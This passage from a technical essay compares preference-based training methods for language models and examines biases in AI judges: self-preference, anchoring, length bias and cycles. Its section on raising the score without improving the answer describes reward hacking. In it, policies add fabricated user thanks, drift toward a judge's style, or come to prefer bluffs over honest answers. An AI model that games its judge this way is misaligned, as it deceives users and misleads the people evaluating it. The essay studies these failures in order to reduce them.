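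Their other results favor NLHF. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always produces it. If none does, the policy stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. Reward maximization can fail in both cases, while NLHF's guarantees hold even if the preference model's probabilities are off, provided the model correctly predicts which response the majority prefers in every pair and its two probabilities for each pair sum to one. These guarantees come from the game rather than from using raw win rates as the payoff, since many other payoffs also provide them. One is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which turns the game back into RLHF when preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

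### How strongly people care

If person 3 in the table of scores above had given A a score of 90 instead of 9, no votes would change, so the equilibrium would not change either.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss this can cause. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, in which a number $b$ sets how reliably people pick the response they value more. At $b = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

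Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for A. The majority votes against it only 62% of the time, because they barely care. Every matchup comes out very close to even, yet A's average utility is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08. If each user supplies just one comparison, no method can tell that A is special. The loss in cases like this can reach a factor of

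$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

or about 2.5 at $b = 5$.

This counts against every method that learns from comparisons, and NLHF handles it as well as any method can. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF never falls short of the best policy within the same KL limit by more than this factor. This is because the equilibrium wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, and it couldn't do that if its own average utility were too far behind.

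RLHF has no such protection, and its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with $b$. In their construction, nearly all the comparisons involve a response C that the KL limit then keeps the policy from choosing. The reward model scores A and B mostly by how each fares against C, so it can rank them in the wrong order. RLHF then picks the one that most people value less. The preference model avoids this mistake because it compares A with B directly.

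This is probably the best theoretical argument for NLHF, and it doesn't require cyclic preferences. But it describes a worst case, with unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The exponential result also relies on comparison data that differs greatly from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

### Cycles in an AI judge's preferences

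If an AI judge supplies the preferences, a cycle can't reflect disagreement between people unless the judge represents several of them. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often such cycles occur in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' responses to the same instructions, two at a time, and averaged the results over both orders of presentation.

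GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in quality. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. The order of the responses affected at least one of its judgments on more than 96% of instructions.

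Position bias doesn't explain every cycle, since some remained on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge changes its criteria when responses are close in quality, perhaps favoring A over B for accuracy and B over C for clarity. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Giving it a checklist of criteria helped slightly. *ELSPR* (2025) treats such cycles as errors and proposes a way to reduce them.

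The pattern suggests that the case for NLHF is weaker with a single AI judge, though both judges are now old and stronger ones may well be more consistent. Most of the cycles look like noise, and an equilibrium policy would vary its answers because of them. This may do little harm with a good judge, because its cycles mostly involve responses of similar quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and both orders, no cycles remained between whole models. NLHF's protection against badly fitted reward scores doesn't depend on cycles, so it could still help with an AI judge.

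### Successors

Online IPO reaches for the same equilibrium with a simpler loss. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, training minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y')}{\pi(y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)} - \frac{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi) - \mathcal{P}(y' \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)^2$$

where the win rates in the second term count as fixed during each update. If the loss is zero for every pair, the policy satisfies the equilibrium formula exactly. Munos and colleagues class online IPO as self-play, while a variant called IPO-MD borrows the mixed opponent from Nash-MD. Later methods include INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), MTPO for conversations with several turns, and EGPO, which takes a look-ahead step before each update to reduce circling.

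Horwitz and colleagues object that all of these optimize an average. A response that wins 60% of the time against every rival response has the same average win rate as one that always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. Their risk-sensitive games replace the average with a measure that gives bad matchups more weight. One such measure averages only the worst quarter of matchups, which would score the first response at 60% and the second at zero.

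They tested this on prompts about safety and counted a win only if an AI judge preferred the response and a separate model rated it safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, their best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same method without the risk adjustment. The standard deviations were about 10 and 12 points, so the gap is uncertain. The same policy also led by 3 to 7 points on the three other sets of prompts, but a milder risk setting did slightly worse than no adjustment on two of them.

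The same framework can give extra weight to groups of annotators who are badly served, which comes closer to addressing the problem of the outvoted 40%. But the main experiments applied the risk adjustment to the opponent's responses, and the group-based experiments sorted prompts by severity of harm rather than by who was judging.

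## The case that AI feedback repeats the judge's errors and values

Reward models and preference models inherit the flaws in the comparisons they learn from. In the RLAIF tests, PaLM 2 Large disagreed with human raters on 22% of the summary pairs. The harm depends more on the direction of the errors than on how often they occur.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses. The longer response is better in 50 of them, and the judge picks the wrong response in 22. If 11 of its errors favor the longer response and 11 favor the shorter, the longer response still wins 50 times. If all 22 favor the longer response, it wins 72 times. The judge is right 78% of the time in both cases, but training on its choices pushes the policy toward longer responses only in the second.

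Lee and colleagues had reason to warn that training may amplify a judge's biases. If longer responses win 72% of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model that learned only length would score them 0.94 higher. The KL penalty in the RLAIF experiments is far too weak to offset a gap that large, so a policy trained to the optimum would write the longer answer almost every time.

Random errors shrink the score gaps between good and bad responses, but they are less of a problem than bias because collecting more labels averages them out. Extra labels from a biased judge only measure its bias more precisely. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common contrast, in which human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. This understates human bias, since people also tend to prefer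 longer answers. But the raters in a large group have many different biases, while a single judge applies the same ones to every pair.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured one such bias. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave a previous score. The previous scores were random numbers below 4, so they carried no information about quality. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect in the case they tested. The judges in the RLAIF and OAIF experiments were given no earlier scores, so this bias can't have affected them, but it is a risk wherever a judge scores successive drafts.

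### Do judges favor their own answers?

The best-known systematic error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own responses more than their quality warrants. Early studies found that models voted for their own answers often enough to suggest bias, and some linked this to an ability to recognize their own writing. But a strong model may vote for its own answers because they are better, so later studies looked only at cases where the judge's answer was worse than the alternative and counted any votes for it as bias.

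Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough to show self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes vote for its own by chance. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge to vote again. They count only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

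Across 37,448 comparisons, the judge's uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods had measured. On news summaries, which one influential early study used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries fewer votes than they gave other models' inferior ones.

Some judges kept a clear bias, though. Gemma 2 9B gave 43.5% of its vote to its own inferior answers on a test of following instructions, and 22.9 points of that remained after the control. Larger models often kept more than small ones. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

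| Judge size (parameters) | Vote for own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

The largest models made few mistakes, so their figures rest on few questions. All the models in the study are also old by now.

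Results for newer models are mixed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other AI judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured bias by comparing how often a judge chose its own response with a baseline from pairs in which it had written neither. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were less fair. Having the judge compare one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

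Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story elements from a pool of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated their own and one another's selections on a 7-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. This advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. One way to reconcile this with Yang and colleagues' result is that judges may prefer prose that reads like their own, and the models in this test did not write the sentences they were judging.

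A bias returned when the judge was told who had made each selection. It gave selections labeled as its own an average score of about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid this by leaving authorship out of the prompt, as the RLAIF and OAIF prompts do.

Self-preference in the narrow sense is a smaller problem for training than for ranking rival models. In OAIF, the current policy writes both responses, so the judge can't favor one because of its author. This also rules out "preference leakage," a term Yang and colleagues mention for favoritism toward particular model families. PaLM 2 Large was related to the policies it judged, but equally so to both responses in every pair. Even a judge that inflated all its scores by the same amount would do no harm in direct RLAIF, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change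 which policy is best.

A preference for familiar style wouldn't cancel out this way. At each step, the judge would tend to pick the response that read more like its own writing, so the policy would drift toward the judge's style.

### Raising the score without improving the answer

A policy can exploit a judge's weaknesses without understanding them, because if a useless feature wins comparisons, training makes it more common. The stray periods and spaces in the RLAIF paper's summaries are a harmless example, and they appeared with human labels as well as AI labels.

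In early OAIF experiments on helpful dialogue, Guo and colleagues found that the policy tended to continue the conversation by itself, adding a message in which the user thanked it for being so helpful. They stopped this by telling the judge to count such responses as unhelpful. The problem was easy to fix because anyone who read the output could see it, but a policy that learned to sound overconfident would be much harder to catch.

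They also used a different model, Gemini Pro, for automatic evaluation, to reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for exploiting its own judge. Gemini Pro agreed with human raters about as often as PaLM 2 Large did, 70% of the time on average. But a second judge can only expose faults it doesn't share with the first, and AI judges often rate longer answers higher, so the human evaluations are the better safeguard.

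Human labels don't prevent over-optimization either. The win rate of offline DPO, which relies on them, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. This has some merit, because a win rate can't go above 100%, whereas a reward model may give an odd response an absurdly high score. But the preference model is also learned from limited data, and a policy that is unbeaten according to the model can still lose to another policy when people judge the responses.

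Suppose most people prefer an honest answer to a bluff, but the preference model wrongly gives the bluff a 55% chance of winning. If these are the only two answers available, the bluff's win rate against any mixture of them is 5 percentage points higher than the honest answer's. At the KL setting in the NLHF experiments, that gap multiplies the SFT baseline's odds of producing the bluff rather than the honest answer by about 500. If the baseline produced both equally often, the equilibrium policy would produce the bluff 99.8% of the time.

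In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested how quickly training against an AI judge can go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. In each case, a copy of the model being trained acted as the judge, and a much stronger Claude Opus model stood in for a human expert.

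The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. When they trained on the weak judge's scores instead, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps as the policy over-optimized for the judge. Even when the researchers used the expert to choose the best stopping point, training on the weak judge's scores produced only 8% of the gain from direct training for stories and 39% for research plans, or about 3 and 7 points.

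*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern with ordinary AI judges. The training judge's rewards kept rising while scores from a separate, gold-standard judge started to fall. In both studies the standard of quality is an AI model, so human graders' scores might start to fall at a different point.

These results don't contradict the success of small judges in the RLAIF and OAIF papers, because that success depended partly on when training stopped. Lee and colleagues shortlisted four versions of each policy, then chose one using an AI judge's win rates and their own reading of about a dozen examples. Guo and colleagues also combined automatic win rates with manual inspection. This is sensible, but it means the published win rates describe policies that people had already checked for obvious problems.

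### Whether judging is easier than answering

On the optimistic view, a judge can be less capable than the policy it trains, because recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, describes self-improvement through RLAIF as relying on this.

Guo and colleagues had PaLM 2 XS judge a larger PaLM 2 S policy on helpful dialogue. With Gemini Pro as the grader, the trained policy beat the SFT baseline 77.36% of the time and offline DPO 59.44% of the time. Using PaLM 2 L as the judge raised these figures to 92.19% and 89.26%. So a weaker judge can improve a stronger policy, though a better judge improves it much more.

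Roytburg and colleagues' data offer a harder test because they include questions the judge had answered incorrectly. On a set of math problems, eleven judges each compared their own wrong answer with a correct one. Ten gave the correct answer more than half of their vote, which supports the idea that judging is easier than answering. But the average was only about 61%, when guessing would give 50%. The samples were small, at 20 to 144 problems per judge, and the judges may have favored their own answers, which would have lowered the figure. Still, much of the advantage of judging over answering seems to disappear on problems the judge can't solve.

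This matters for the hope that AI feedback could supervise models whose work people can't evaluate. People could easily check the dialogue in the weaker-judge test, so someone reading the responses would have noticed if the XS judge had gone badly wrong. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the judge's calibration and reasoning ability as the limit on AI feedback. A developer can measure those where answers are known, but for research plans or long legal arguments there may be no reliable answer to measure them against.

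### Whose values the judge applies

AI feedback does give developers an unusually direct way to change what training rewards. With OAIF, they may only need to edit a sentence in the judge's prompt, whereas with RLHF they have to collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model.

Guo and colleagues showed this with length. When they told the judge to favor "helpful and short" responses, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 90, and a "very short" instruction reduced it to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and then 3.26, barely above the SFT baseline's 3.19. The researchers argue that the same approach could extend to values such as impartiality and would help developers respond to differences between cultures and changes over time.

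Length is an easy case, however, because everyone agrees on what it means and anyone can count the tokens. An instruction to be impartial leaves the judge to decide what impartiality requires. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that when a language model decides whether a principle applies, it draws on its pretraining data for the meaning of the words and for intuitions about how to use them. Even if a public body wrote the principle, as in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the model would still interpret it.

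OAIF's harmlessness prompt specifies some values and leaves others to the AI judge. The developers told the judge to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, a choice that anyone reading the prompt can see and dispute. They also asked it to consider whether a response was offensive, or gave sensitive advice "without modesty or care." What counted as offensive or immodest depended on PaLM 2's interpretation. If PaLM 2 applies these words differently than the product's users would, readers can't tell from the prompt.

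Ye and Benton's attempts to improve their weak judges suggest that, at least on these tasks, instructing a judge works less well than training it, even when an expert's standard is available to copy. They repeatedly gave the judge new rubrics based on the expert's written feedback. This achieved up to 35% of the possible gain on stories, with little improvement after the first update. On research plans, it did no better than the original grading prompt. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's evaluations could achieve the full gain in both settings.

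### Adding a small amount of human judgment

The same experiments also point to a compromise, in which scarce expert feedback keeps correcting a more readily available judge. Ye and Benton trained the policy against the judge for a while, collected the expert's views on the policy's latest responses, fine-tuned the judge on them, and then resumed training. For research plans, this matched direct training on the expert's scores with a tenth of the expert feedback. For stories, matching direct training took a third of the expert feedback, while getting about 80% of the gain took as little as a twentieth.

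The written explanations were important because a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores could be over-optimized within 200 steps of every update. Even with the savings, the expert still has a lot to do. The lightest version for stories began with 3,000 evaluations and added 1,500 at each update, which is easy for Claude Opus but would be hard for a small group of specialists. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

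Another approach is to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of RLHF, point to 2026 work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with limited human data. For example, the judge from the start of this section picks the longer response 72% of the time when the true figure is 50%. Developers could have people label 200 randomly chosen pairs that the judge has also labeled. The judge's rate on those pairs would be about 22 points higher than the human rate, and subtracting that difference from the judge's rate on the whole dataset would bring the estimate back to about 50%.

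The gain in precision is modest. With a very large number of AI labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 290 of them. Lee and colleagues pooled the two kinds of label, which does not make this correction, and saw no improvement.

The correction in this example also addresses only one bias, which the developers already suspected. A reward model responds to many features of a response, and detecting a bias in any of them requires enough human labels. The correction also can't be more accurate than those labels. If the raters share the judge's bias toward long answers, the two sets of labels will agree, leaving no difference to subtract.
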